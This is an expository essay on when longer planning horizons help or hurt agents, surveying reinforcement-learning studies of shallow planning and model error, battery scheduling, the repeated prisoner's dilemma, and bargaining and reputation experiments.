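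These worlds probably make the best horizon look shorter than it usually is. Each action moves the agent at random to one of half the states, so the effects of a choice fade within a few steps. In *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, Lefebvre and Durand (2025) found that in similar worlds, even an agent that had an exact model but considered only immediate rewards lost, on average, just a few percent of the achievable value. An agent with a short horizon would lose far more in a world where an early choice, such as which profession to train for, restricts every later one.

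Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of a problem that limit how much an agent loses by planning over a short horizon. Two of them are how much the agent's actions affect which state comes next and how much states differ in long-run value. If either is zero, an agent that considers only immediate reward does as well as one that plans further ahead. A website that recommends articles comes close to this case if today's recommendation has no effect on what readers will want tomorrow.

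Limited computing can have the same effect as limited data. Jiang and colleagues also tested a planner on RockSample, a problem in which a rover collects rocks on a map. The planner had accurate rules but could sample only some of the possible futures. An intermediate lookahead depth scored best whether the planner sampled 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 futures per decision, and the best depth increased with the number of samples.

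### Compounding errors in learned world models

A learned model often predicts one step at a time and uses each prediction as the starting point for the next. Errors can then build on one another, which researchers call compounding model error. Suppose each one-step prediction has a 95% chance of being right and a single mistake makes every later step wrong. A six-step prediction is then entirely right about 74% of the time, and a 20-step prediction about 36%.

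*HaM-World* (2026) measured the effect in a program that learned to control simulated robots. The program generates many sequences of actions, estimates their rewards with its learned model, and carries out the first action of the best sequence. It then plans again from a new observation. After training, the researchers changed only how many steps ahead the program planned, which was normally six.

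| Task | Score at 6 steps | Best score | Depth with the best score | Score at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | 58.9 | 63.6 | 12 | 61.7 |
| Running | 184.4 | 196.2 | 14 | 168.1 |
| Spinning an object with a finger | 254.0 | 254.0 | 6 | 36.0 |
| Reaching a target with an arm | 150.6 | 150.6 | 6 | 126.0 |

When the program planned 20 steps ahead instead of six, it did worse on three of the four tasks and took over three times as long to plan. Its prediction error on the spinning task was 16 times as large at 20 steps as at three. The pole task, the only one where planning 20 steps ahead beat planning six, had the smallest prediction error at 20 steps.

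Prediction error cannot fully explain the decline. The reaching task had the largest error at 20 steps but lost only 16% of its score, while the spinning task lost 86%. The program had trained with a depth of six, so the greater depths were unfamiliar. It also tried the same number of action sequences at every depth, although there are many more possible sequences of 20 actions than of six. Some of the decline may come from trying too small a share of the possible sequences.

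The experiment varied how many steps the program looked ahead, but not how heavily it weighted later rewards. At the end of each imagined sequence, the program added a learned estimate of all later rewards, with a discount factor of 0.99. Even at a depth of six, it was therefore choosing actions based on rewards over a much longer period. As with the chess networks, the learned estimate replaced part of the search.

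The relative accuracy of two models can also depend on how far ahead they predict. *HaM-World* compared its model with the one used by an earlier program, TD-MPC2. The new model had the smaller error on all four tasks at three and five steps, but the larger error on all four at 20 steps.

### When foresight stops adding anything

Even with a perfect model, an agent eventually stops benefiting from a longer planning horizon. In any Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the best policy stops changing once the discount factor exceeds a threshold, which Lefebvre and Durand call the Blackwell discount factor. Planning with a discount factor above this threshold cannot improve the policy, and it can make the policy worse if the model contains errors.

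*Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) shows both effects in simulated batteries that buy electricity when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Every three hours, the operator receives a new price forecast, plans over a fixed window and carries out the first three hours of the plan. The researchers varied the length of the window (up to 36 hours), the speed of the battery and the size of the forecast errors.

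Revenue typically stopped rising once the planning window reached 5 to 8 hours for a battery that can charge fully in one hour, and 16 to 24 hours for one that needs four. A fast battery can empty and refill several times before tomorrow evening, so tomorrow evening's price doesn't affect what it should do now.

Larger forecast errors shortened the best window. The table gives the best window, in hours, for artificial prices modelled on Estonia's day-ahead market, where traders buy and sell electricity for the following day.

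| Charging time of the battery | Almost perfect forecasts | Errors typical of the day-ahead market | Three times those errors | Ten times those errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 4 hours | 26 | 19 | 8 | 5 |
| 8 hours | 28 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 24 hours | 28 | 15 | 9 | 6 |

The largest forecast errors are about the size of those in Estonia's balancing market, which corrects last-minute gaps between supply and demand. Slow batteries could benefit most from seeing a day ahead, but with errors this large, their best planning window was hardly longer than a fast battery's.

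Revenue was often almost the same over a wide range of planning windows, so finding the exact best one mattered little. In other cases, planning too far ahead was expensive. One four-hour battery lost as much as 30% of its revenue at windows longer than the best one when prices were less variable and errors were typical of the day-ahead market.

The simulated operator treated every forecast inside the window as certain and ignored everything outside it. An operator that gave distant forecasts less weight might be able to use a longer window without the same losses, which de-Miguel-Rodriguez and colleagues suggested as a next step but did not test.

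Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, studied how much lookahead common test problems require, using 155 environments without randomness from Atari games, other video games and grid puzzles. For each state, they calculated which action would bring the most reward if the agent acted at random from then on. An agent that always chose that action played perfectly in about two-thirds of the environments, including 80 of the 95 that PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, could solve, but only 24 of the 60 that it could not.

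An agent could therefore do well in most of these environments without planning its later moves. It still had to take later rewards into account, because the calculation counted every reward up to the end of the game. The games were also short, lasting 10 to 200 steps. The results of Laidlaw and colleagues are evidence that deep search is often unnecessary, but they provide little evidence about whether patience is unnecessary too.

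### Agents that cannot see everything

An agent may also have an accurate model but be unable to tell which state it is in. Lefebvre and Durand made some states indistinguishable to the agent in 10,000 random ten-state worlds. The Blackwell discount factor tended to fall as the number of distinguishable states fell, and it was zero when every state looked the same. The agent can then only repeat one action, so it should pick the one with the highest average reward.

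Lefebvre and Durand also trained agents to balance a pole on a moving cart, using five discount factors between 0 and 0.98. With accurate sensors, the agents with the highest discount factor balanced the pole longest. With moderate sensor noise, some agents with lower discount factors did better. With heavy noise, none of the agents learned the task. These agents used PPO, which learns from experience without building a model of the world, so short horizons may help even when the agent doesn't plan explicitly.

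The agents in the merged worlds chose each action from their latest observation alone. An agent with a memory could combine several observations to work out where it was, and might then benefit from a longer horizon again. Poor observation reduces what an agent can gain by looking further ahead, but it does not make an agent with a short horizon better off than one that can see clearly.

### Better models and flexible horizons

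If long horizons hurt performance because of model errors, better models should make longer horizons worthwhile again. Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues tested this in *POMRL* (2022) with agents that faced a series of related tasks. In a ten-state world, the agent's model combined its few observations of a task with the true average of the transition probabilities across all the tasks. The more weight the average received, the smaller the agent's planning loss and the longer its best planning horizon, even without more data from the task itself.

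In practice, an agent would have to estimate the average from earlier tasks. Khetarpal and colleagues proved an upper bound on the average planning loss that falls as the agent completes more tasks and as the tasks become more alike. Experience with other tasks can therefore support a longer horizon, so an established firm may be right to plan further ahead than a newcomer with the same local data. Experience can extend the horizon only so far in chaotic systems, where even tiny errors soon ruin a forecast.

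The air hockey matches described earlier are also evidence against a general rule favouring short horizons. They are among the few tests of a learned model in direct competition, and the agent with the longest horizon won.

An agent can use different horizons in different situations. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, by Xiao, Wu and colleagues, describes a program that compares each predicted next state with the real one and learns how these errors add up from different starting points. Where the total is large, the program gives less weight to long predictions. It was tested in a maze of four rooms, with a model that was exact in three rooms and predicted random positions in the fourth. The program learned to look further ahead in the three accurate rooms. It did better than a program without a model, and better than one that used the same lookahead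 everywhere, which failed to learn the task.

This method works only in states the agent has already visited, because it needs real outcomes to compare with the predictions. A simpler method holds back some of the data and uses it to choose one horizon for the whole problem. Jiang and colleagues split the agent's observations into three parts, planned with two of them and scored the resulting policy on the third, repeating this until each part had been used for scoring. They tested each planning discount factor this way and kept the one with the best score. This performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor for each amount of data, whereas no single fixed factor did well for all amounts. With very few observations, the scores become unreliable and may make a myopic policy look better than it is.

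### Two rivals with the same data

Suppose two companies own identical batteries, buy the same forecasts and are too small to affect the price of electricity. One plans 10 hours ahead and the other 30. If the forecasts are poor, the company with the shorter horizon may outearn the other. The single-agent results apply directly to contests of this kind because neither competitor affects the other's payoff.

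These studies don't show that a company would gain by caring less about the future, because all their agents aimed for, or were scored on, rewards over a longer period than the one they planned for in detail. A patient agent can choose a short planning horizon while its data are poor and lengthen it as they improve, but an agent that values only near-term rewards has no reason to lengthen it. The patient courier could also stay at home for another year and see how more couriers fare in the other towns.

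The agents in Jiang and colleagues' experiments were also given their data. In most real contests, an agent has to use resources now to gather information that helps it later, so a patient agent has more reason to gather it. The patient agent would then have more data than its rival, and might have a better model as well as a longer horizon. Where more patient agents do not have more accurate models, as may be the case among traders, an agent's success depends on both how patient it is and how accurate its model is.

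Rivals also change the environment an agent is trying to model. If the two battery companies were large, each would push up the price in the hours when it charged, and each would adjust as it learned the other's habits. Old observations would become less reliable, which favours a shorter planning horizon. But a company that could predict its rival's response might gain from planning further ahead. The battery simulations cannot show which effect would be larger, because the operator's actions do not affect prices in them.

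## Foresight in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Looking further ahead can leave an agent worse off when a rival can react to its foresight. The repeated prisoner's dilemma is one of the simplest games in which this happens. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In *Three steps ahead*, Heller (2015) uses a version in which each player gets A points if both cooperate (A is greater than 1) and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets A + 1 points and the other gets 0. If A is 5, defecting always gives a player one extra point in that round and reduces the other player's score by five.

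### Backward induction

Suppose two players know that they will play exactly ten rounds. In round ten, neither has any future cooperation to protect, so both defect. Nothing they do in round nine can change that, so they have no reason to cooperate in round nine either. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. When A is 5, two players who follow this reasoning fully defect in every round and earn 10 points each, while two players who defect only in the last round earn 46 each.

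However, a player gains by looking one step further ahead than the other and defecting a round sooner. Someone who defects from round nine onwards, against a player who defects only in round ten, finishes with 47 points to the other's 41. That is 1 point more than if both had waited until round ten. If the other player learns to do the same, both finish with 42, which is 4 points less than if both had waited.

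In experiments on the repeated prisoner's dilemma, people usually cooperate until the last few rounds, and some consistently look fewer steps ahead than others. Thinking one more step ahead takes little effort in such a simple game, so Heller asks why everyone does not learn to look further, and how the people who look least far ahead survive.

### Heller's model

In Heller's model, each player chooses a foresight ability before the game. A player with ability Lk learns the end date when k rounds remain. The number of rounds is random and usually large, so until then a player knows only that the game will probably continue. Points in late rounds count as much as points in early ones, so the abilities differ in foresight, not patience.

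Each player also has a probability p of learning the rival's ability, for example from the rival's past behaviour, and otherwise knows nothing about it. Heller uses the choice of ability to represent cultural evolution, in which more successful types become more common.

Heller describes a population of only L1 and L3 players. Until they learn the end date, they all follow a rule called Pavlov, which is to cooperate in the first round and after that defect only if the two players chose differently in the previous round. L1 players defect in the last round, while L3 players defect in the last two, and also in the round before those if they have seen that their rival is another L3.

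Heller proves that this population is evolutionarily stable, meaning that a small group of newcomers who play differently cannot displace it. The proof uses a slightly weakened definition of stability that allows for occasional mistakes.

### The last three rounds

Everyone in this population cooperates until three rounds remain, so the types can play differently only in those three rounds. Let A be 5 and p be 0.5, and suppose that players lose no points for thinking ahead. Two L1 players cooperate twice and then defect, so each gets 5 + 5 + 1, or 11 points. When an L1 player meets an L3 player, both cooperate once, then the L3 player defects alone, then both defect. The L3 player gets 5 + 6 + 1, or 12 points, and the L1 player gets 5 + 0 + 1, or 6.

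When two L3 players meet, their scores depend on whether each recognises the other. If neither does, they cooperate once and then defect twice, for 7 points each. If both do, they defect in all three rounds and get 3 each. If only one does, that player gets 8 and the other gets 2. With p at 0.5, an L3 player is equally likely to score 7, 3, 8 or 2, so the average is 5.

| Player's ability | Points against L1 | Points against L3 | Average if half the population is L1 and half is L3 |
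|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 11 | 6 | 8.5 |
| L2 | 12 | 4.5 | 8.25 |
| L3 | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |

When half the players are L1 and half are L3, both types average 8.5. If the share of L1 players rises to 60%, they average 9.0 and L3 players average 9.2, so L3 players become more common again. If the share of L1 players falls to 40%, they average 8.0 and L3 players average 7.8, so L1 players become more common again.

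An L3 player plans further ahead than an L1 player and beats it by six points whenever they meet. But the longer horizon gives L3 players no advantage in average earnings or survival in the population, and they never take over.

L1 players remain competitive because they do better than L3 players when a far-sighted rival recognises them. An L3 player who knows that its rival is L1 can earn 6 points by defecting three rounds from the end, but the rival will then defect too, bringing the total to 8. Waiting one more round gives it 12, so it cooperates for an extra round, which also benefits the L1 player. It gains nothing by waiting against another L3 player, who will defect in the next round anyway. As a result, an L1 player gets 6 points from an L3 rival whether or not the rival recognises it, while an L3 player averages 7.5 if the rival does not recognise it and 2.5 if the rival does.

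A short planning horizon commits an L1 player to cooperating because the player cannot foresee the end of the game. An L3 player could promise to cooperate until the last round, but its rival would have no reason to believe the promise. A patient player can sometimes commit itself by building a reputation.

The model also shows that a far-sighted planner can do worse than a short-sighted one even when it copies the short-sighted player's rule exactly. If an L3 player copies an L1 player's rule but an L3 rival has recognised it as L3, the rival defects three rounds from the end and the player earns 2 points instead of 6. The rival is responding to the player's ability, which copying moves does not change.

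Looking more than three rounds ahead gives players no advantage in this population. L4 and even L50 players do best by behaving like L3 players, and they earn the same. L2 players do worse than the two surviving types, L1 and L3, because they lack both the commitment of L1 players and the early warning of L3 players.

Everyone can end up better off if foresight carries a small penalty. If L3 players lose 0.1 points for their ability, their share falls from 50% to 45%. Both types then average 8.75 points instead of 8.5, because there are fewer L3 players to end cooperation early.

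### When the result fails

When A is 5 and there is no penalty for thinking, the mix of L1 and L3 players is stable only if p is between 0.3125 and 0.8. As p rises through this range, the share of L1 players rises from 20% to about 69%.

If p is too low, L3 players rarely recognise each other, so they lose little when they meet, and they become very common. Once they make up more than 80% of the population, a far-sighted player does better by defecting against an unrecognised rival three rounds from the end, and the pattern breaks down. If p is too high, a player who sees four rounds ahead and recognises an L3 rival can assume the rival has probably recognised it too and will defect in the next round. It then does better by defecting first, and the race towards longer horizons resumes.

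Cooperation must also be valuable enough. At A = 4 the stable range for p shrinks to 0.44–0.75, and below about A = 3.15 it disappears. Short-sighted players therefore survive only when the payoff from cooperation is several times that from mutual defection and players can often, but not always, recognise foresight in others.

The game has many other stable outcomes. In one, every player is L1 and always defects. In others, all players have foresight of the same length, which can be any length, and repeat a fixed cycle such as two rounds of cooperation and one of defection. Heller's mix is the only stable outcome when A is above 3, thinking costs are low, and players are assumed to cooperate early in the game as long as nobody has defected.

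Heller defends this assumption with experiments in which people cooperate early, and with a calculation of how easily newcomers could upset the alternatives. If each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, and A is 5, a population that always defects loses out to newcomers playing Pavlov once the newcomers make up 0.25% of the total. The group needed gets smaller as the expected length of the game increases. For the mix of L1 and L3 players, the group needed does not shrink towards zero.

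Deception is a more serious problem, because far-sighted players have a strong incentive to pass as short-sighted. If they can do so perfectly and without effort, the only equilibrium is for everyone to defect in every round. Heller also analyses a version in which players can put effort into deceiving rivals and detecting their deception. A similar mix can then survive, in which L1 players put no effort into either and L3 players put effort into looking like L1 players.

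### What lies beyond the horizon

Heller's L1 players are short-sighted only about the end of the game. They assume the game will probably continue, so they cooperate to keep the rival cooperating. An agent that cared only about the current round would defect every time, and two such agents would each earn 1 point a round.

*Limited Foresight May Force Cooperation* (Jehiel, 2001) models short foresight differently. Each player correctly forecasts a fixed number of coming rounds, and its judgment of what it will earn next depends partly on a random state of mind. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, such players may cooperate in every round but cannot always defect. This supports Heller's finding that short foresight can help two players cooperate. But Jehiel fixes how far the players see, so the result does not show whether they would survive in competition with players who see further.

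Heller uses the evaluation function in a chess program as an analogy for how players in his model and Jehiel's value the future beyond their horizon. In a repeated game, the "position" is the history of play, since it affects what the rival will do next. Heller's players base their valuation on this history, while players in Jehiel's model value the future at random, independently of the history. According to Heller, a player in Jehiel's model who looks one step ahead would usually defect against a Pavlov player, which does not match how people behave in experiments. A short-sighted agent's performance therefore depends heavily on what it assumes about the future beyond its horizon.

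### The evolution of strategic reasoning

Other economists have studied how deeply players reason about each other, which is a different ability from planning far ahead. The two are linked in the repeated prisoner's dilemma because a player must take another step of reasoning about the rival for each further round of backward induction.

Stahl (1991), in *Evolution of Smart-n Players*, mixed players of increasing smartness with "dumb" ones who always take the same action. When reasoning leads to a single action, such as defection in a one-round prisoner's dilemma, dumb players who always take that action do as well as the smartest players. If there is a limit to how smart players can be, the smart ones never drive out the dumb ones.

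The result depends on everyone playing the same game over and over. Stahl concedes that smart players would probably do better if the game kept changing and dumb players could not tell one game from another. He argues that the smart players' advantage would disappear again if dumb players could inherit a separate fixed response for each game, but this becomes less plausible as the number of possible games grows.

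Stennek (2000), in *The survival value of assuming others to be rational*, considered players who realise that one action is worse than another whatever the rival does. Stennek found that rational players survive if, and only if, they respond by choosing the better action more often and leave the probabilities of their other good options unchanged. A commuter who discovers that the bus is always slower than the train gains by taking the train on days they would have taken the bus. If they cycle on some of those days instead, the discovery may leave them worse off.

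The closest parallel to Heller's model is in *Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009). Type 0 players choose at random, type 1 players choose the best response to type 0, and each higher type responds to the mix of types below it. One of the games they play is the traveller's dilemma, in which two players each name a whole number between 2 and 200. If the numbers match, both receive that amount. Otherwise, the player who named the lower number receives that number plus 2, and the other receives it minus 2. Each player does best by naming a number just below the rival's, so the only equilibrium is for both to name 2.

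The deepest reasoners take over when players cannot see each other's types, but shallow reasoners can survive when higher types can recognise lower ones. A type 1 player who meets a type 2 player names 196. The type 2 player expects this and names 195, so the type 2 player gets 197 and the type 1 player gets 193. But two type 2 players recognise each other as equals, name 2 and get 2 each. A rare type 1 player in a population of type 2 players therefore earns far more than everyone else, and type 1 spreads.

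This depends on Mohlin's assumption that equals recognise each other and play the equilibrium, although two alternative assumptions gave similar results. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), also finds that lower and higher types coexist under plausible conditions. In both the traveller's dilemma and Heller's game, limited reasoners survive only if opponents can recognise their type. In a game where players only need to coordinate, such as choosing which side of the road to drive on, Mohlin found that every type above 0 did equally well.

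Devaine, Hollard and Daunizeau (2014) reached a related conclusion in *Theory of Mind*, using simulated players who learn about each other as they play. Cooperative games favoured players with less sophisticated reasoning, and the limits of human reasoning could be explained without the biological burden of a larger brain. Even in competitive games, sophisticated players could not fully exploit simpler ones because they had too little information about their opponents.

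### How people play near the end

In the 1980s, Selten and Stoecker had people play a series of ten-round prisoner's dilemmas. Players usually cooperated for the first six rounds and began to defect only in the last four. After one player defected, both almost always defected for the rest of the game. As the players gained experience, the first defection came earlier, as if they were slowly learning backward induction. Andreoni and Miller later found the opposite, with players waiting longer to defect as they gained experience.

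*Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) explains the conflict by reanalysing raw data from five experiments with 340 people and adding a new experiment. Beginners often switch between cooperation and defection. With practice, they learn to cooperate as long as the other player does, up to some round near the end, and to defect from then on. This reduces early defections and makes the average first defection come later. But among pairs who have established cooperation, the first defection comes earlier with experience in every version of the game. The payoffs and the number of rounds determine which effect is stronger. Average cooperation rose with experience in games of more than eight rounds and fell in games of fewer than eight.

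Competition therefore does seem to push people towards longer foresight, but slowly. Embrey and colleagues fitted a learning model to each player and simulated much longer play. In simulations where the payoffs favoured cooperation, the cooperation rate kept falling but remained noticeable even after a great deal of experience.

The slow decline is evidence against a stable mix of short-sighted and far-sighted players, at least in these experiments. It does not refute Heller's model, because laboratory subjects usually play anonymous strangers. Anonymity keeps p close to 0, where the model has no stable population that cooperates early. A better test would let players learn how far ahead their opponents had looked in earlier games.

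It is also unclear how much of this cooperation comes from limited foresight. People cooperate more in longer games, possibly because they find it hard to reason back through many rounds. But longer games also make cooperation more valuable. Suppose a player cooperates until the other player defects. With A at 5, this strategy beats always defecting in a two-round game if there is at least a 25% chance that the other player is also using it. In a ten-round game, a chance of about 3% is enough. When Embrey and colleagues varied the number of rounds but adjusted the payoffs to keep the value of cooperation constant, first-round cooperation hardly changed.

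Kreps and colleagues proved in 1982 that players with perfect foresight might also cooperate until near the end if they thought the other player might be committed to returning cooperation for cooperation. The timing of the first defection is therefore not enough to determine how far ahead a player sees.

Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021), in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, looked for limited foresight in a different kind of game, one that ends at random. They reanalysed about 145,000 decisions from 12 experiments and found three types of player: defectors, cautious cooperators and strong cooperators. Both kinds of cooperator usually cooperate after mutual cooperation, defect after mutual defection, and choose at random after only one player defects. They differ mainly in how likely they are to cooperate in the first round.

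The cooperators behaved as if they gave no weight to rewards after the current round. They kept cooperating after mutual cooperation even when defecting would have earned them much more on average. Backhaus and Breitmoser explained this with a dislike of unequal payoffs, which can make cooperation attractive without thought of the future. They scored models of the cooperators' choices on a scale from 0% for random guessing to 100% for the best possible fit. A model based on actual payoffs and accurate beliefs about opponents scored 23%. The score rose to 63% when they added the dislike of unequal payoffs, to 74% when they also added the belief that the opponent is of the same type, and to 93% when they then added limited foresight.

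Limited foresight improved the fit by less than the dislike of inequality did, though its contribution might have been different if it had been added earlier. The players did not ignore the future entirely, because there were fewer defectors when games were likely to last longer. The abstract of the published article, *Individual strategy choice in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2026), keeps the three types and the finding that cooperators respond little to expected payoffs, but no longer mentions limited foresight. The experiments are better evidence that people can cooperate without planning ahead than that they are unable to plan.

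### Other games where foresight destroys joint gains

Heller expects similar results in other games where looking ahead makes both players worse off, such as the centipede game. Two players take turns choosing whether to take most of a pot of money or pass and let it grow. Suppose the pot starts at 5 and doubles with each pass, and whoever takes it gets 80% and leaves 20%. After four passes the game ends, and the player who did not make the last pass gets the 80%. On the fourth turn, taking the pot earns 32 and passing earns 16, so the player takes it. Knowing this, the other player would take it on the third turn. The same reasoning applies back to the first turn, when the first player takes 4 and leaves 1. Two players who did not look ahead could have kept passing and shared 80.

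*Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) models natural selection in this game. Players who reason only a limited number of steps flourish if they sometimes reason incorrectly and the pot makes continuing tempting enough. They also evolve a bias towards optimism, and their average behaviour is close to that of people in experiments.

Gift exchange in hunter-gatherer societies has a similar structure, because each gift makes sense only if the giver expects the relationship to continue. The competing producers described earlier are another example, as are many shared resources with a known end date. Two fishing companies that limit their catch to preserve a stock have less reason to do so as their licences approach expiry, and whichever stops first catches more.

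Speculative bubbles unravel by the same logic, since nobody wants to be the last to buy. According to Embrey and colleagues, experiments have found that bubbles are more likely when traders need more steps of reasoning to rule them out. But one trader's profit in a bubble is largely another's loss, so traders as a group lose little when foresight prevents one.

Foresight that hurts agents in one kind of game may help them in another, and most agents play many kinds. Heller argues that short-sighted players can still survive if games that punish foresight are common enough. In the worked example, however, the short-sighted players' position is fragile. If L3 players earned an extra 0.6 points per match because foresight helped them elsewhere, their share would reach 80%. With any larger bonus, they would gain by defecting a round earlier against unrecognised rivals, and the stable mix would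 break down.

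## Patience in bargaining and reputation

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, far-sighted players lost part of their advantage because rivals reacted to their foresight. In other games, the rival's reaction helps the far-sighted player. A seller who can easily wait may get a better offer from a buyer who knows this, and a firm that will accept losses now to protect later profits may scare off competitors. Economists have proved a result for each case, though both results concern patience rather than lookahead depth.

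### Taking turns to make offers

In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, Rubinstein (1982) analysed two players who have to divide a pie of size 1. Player 1 proposes a split. If player 2 accepts, the game ends. Otherwise, player 2 makes the next proposal one period later, and they keep taking turns, with no last round. Players 1 and 2 have discount factors d1 and d2.

Let x be the share that player 1 keeps when proposing and y the share that player 2 keeps when proposing. Player 2 can refuse an offer, wait one period and keep y, which is worth d2·y today. Player 2 will therefore accept any offer worth at least that much, and player 1 has no reason to offer more:

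1 − x = d2·y

The same reasoning applies when player 2 proposes:

1 − y = d1·x

Substituting for y gives x = 1 − d2(1 − d1·x), and solving for x gives the first proposer's share:

x = (1 − d2)/(1 − d1·d2)

This is the only equilibrium in which each player's plan remains best at every stage of the game. Crawford (2013) points out in *Behavioural Economics* that player 2 accepts the first offer, so there is no delay.

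A proposer with a discount factor of 0.9 facing a responder with 0.8 gets 0.2/0.28, or 71% of the surplus. If the less patient player proposes first, that player gets 0.1/0.28, or 36%, and the more patient player gets 64%. The more patient player therefore gets the larger share in either role. If both have a discount factor of 0.9, the proposer gets 53%.

The formula is simpler in terms of effective horizons. If the proposer's horizon is H1 and the other player's is H2, the proposer's share is H1/(H1 + H2 − 1). Discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8 give horizons of 10 and 5 periods, and a share of 10/14, or 71%. Doubling both horizons only lowers the share to 69%. A player gains by being more patient than the other, but the split hardly changes when both become more patient.

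The patient player's gain is entirely the other player's loss, because the total they divide is fixed. The players agree at once, so the patient player never has to wait. It gets the larger share because the other player believes it would wait.

### Experiments with unequal patience

The model assumes that both players know both discount factors. It also assumes common knowledge of rationality, meaning that each player is rational, knows the other is, knows the other knows this, and so on. In most experiments, researchers make the discount factors known by shrinking the sum to be divided after each rejected offer.

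Ochs and Roth (1989) studied bargaining games of two or three rounds, in which the money often shrank faster for one player than for the other. In a two-round game, a responder who rejects the first offer could in theory demand everything that is left. The first offer should therefore give the responder a share equal to their discount factor, which is 40% of the money if the factor is 0.4 and 60% if it is 0.6. In practice, neither the discount factors nor the number of rounds had much effect on the offers, and proposers tended to keep slightly more than half.

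In Ochs and Roth's bargaining experiments, responders rejected roughly 15% of first offers, and many then asked for less money than they had just turned down. For example, a responder with a discount factor of 0.4 who rejects 45% of the pie loses by waiting, because even the whole pie in the next round would be worth only 40% to her. Ochs and Roth inferred that bargainers cared about something besides money. According to Zwick and Mak, in *Gaming with Fairness*, the bargainers were refusing to be treated unfairly more than they were trying to be fair.

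Zwick and Mak also describe an experiment by Weg and colleagues with no fixed last round, which is closer to the original model. The theory predicted that first movers would get 91% of the pie if their discount factor was 0.9 and the other player's was 0.5, 60% if both were 0.67, and 18% if theirs was 0.5 and the other player's was 0.9. The average shares were in the opposite order. The results fitted well with a rule that both players receive equal money. For example, if the players agree in the second round, when one player's money has shrunk by a tenth and the other's by half, the patient player needs only 36% of the pie for both to receive the same amount.

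The theory predicted behavior much better when each round of delay cost the players a fixed sum. In this version of the game, a first mover with the lower cost should get the whole amount. Rapoport and colleagues had people divide 30 shekels, and each round of delay cost one player 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. With experience, the players with the lower cost generally got what the theory predicted, even though the splits were extremely unequal.

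Weg and Zwick then found that this advantage depended on whether the weaker side could quit. Their players divided $20, and delay cost them $0.10 or $2.00 a round. In some games, players could quit, which left both with nothing. By the third time players with the lower cost moved first, they were getting at least 80% of the money in 59% of games without the quit option and in none of the games with it. In theory, the option should not have mattered, because quitting gains the quitter nothing. Players with the higher cost used it in only 4 of 108 games. Low waiting costs seem to bring a large share mainly when the other side cannot quit.

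Bargainers may also hold out for an equal split but not for more. *A Little Behavioralism Can Go a Long Way* (Binmore and Swierzbinski, 2006) describes games in which the possible deals included 4 for each player, or 8 for player I and 2 for player II. The theory predicts 8 and 2 when the discount factors are 0.9 for player I and 0.8 for player II, and 4 each when the factors are exchanged. The players first practised against a computer that steered them towards one of these deals, then played 16 games against each other. When the practice had favoured player I but the theory predicted 4 each, agreements moved steadily towards 4 each. When the theory predicted 8 and 2, agreements hardly moved towards that deal, whichever one the players had practised. Patience therefore helped player II to reach an equal split but did much less to help player I get more than an equal split.

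Binmore and Swierzbinski attribute this to a minority who learn slowly and stick to what they think is fair. Their calculations suggest that such a group can significantly change the outcome even if all its members eventually learn to play strategically.

Bargainers depart from the equilibrium partly because they care about fairness and partly because they look only a little way ahead. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) recorded what information people looked up on a computer during a bargaining game and found that they did not reason back from the last round. Players made only slightly lower offers to robots, which have no feelings about fairness. Training quickly taught people to reason backwards, but when trained players bargained with untrained ones, offers moved only halfway to the equilibrium.

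### When the delay is real

Shrinking the money in a bargaining experiment only imitates the effect of waiting. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) used real delays, with 348 students bargaining in pairs over $50. In one version, each rejection delayed one player's payment by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this. They assigned the delays at random, so any difference in behaviour was due to the delays and not to the students' personalities.

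In their first offers, players with the weekly delay asked for 54.1% on average, and players with the monthly delay asked for 52.1%. The difference was statistically significant but small, and about half of all first offers were equal splits. The design limited the size of the difference, because every rejection also carried a 25% chance of ending the game with nothing for either player. If players valued money 1% less for each week of delay, the theory would predict demands of about 60% and 55%.

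Much of the advantage seems to come from the other player's desire for money today. Kim and colleagues ran a second version in which all payments arrived a week later, so nobody could be paid on the day of the experiment. Both groups now asked for 53.2% on average, although a difference remained among players who asked for more than half. In a third version, each rejection delayed both players' payments by a week, but only one player could be paid on the day of the experiment. The player who had to wait at least a week asked for 53.3%, compared with 51.9% for the other. A constant discount factor predicts no difference between them. People who put extra weight on immediate rewards become weaker bargainers when one is available, and their opponents appear to exploit this.

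Kim and colleagues also measured how patient some of the students were and found that this was only weakly related to how they bargained. In an earlier experiment by Manzini, proposers learned their opponents' measured discount factors, but their offers were almost unrelated to those factors. A difference in patience may need to be obvious to both sides before it affects the deal.

A bargainer who cannot prove its patience can try to look stubborn instead. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, tested a model in which some players never back down from their demands. As the model predicts, other participants imitated these players to gain a reputation as hard bargainers.

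### Building a reputation

Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, studied a long-lived player that faces a series of opponents, each of whom plays once but knows everything that happened before. They proved that a very patient player can secure nearly its Stackelberg payoff, which is what it would earn if it could commit to its best strategy first and let each opponent respond. The result requires only that opponents initially believe there is some chance, however small, that the player will always use that strategy.

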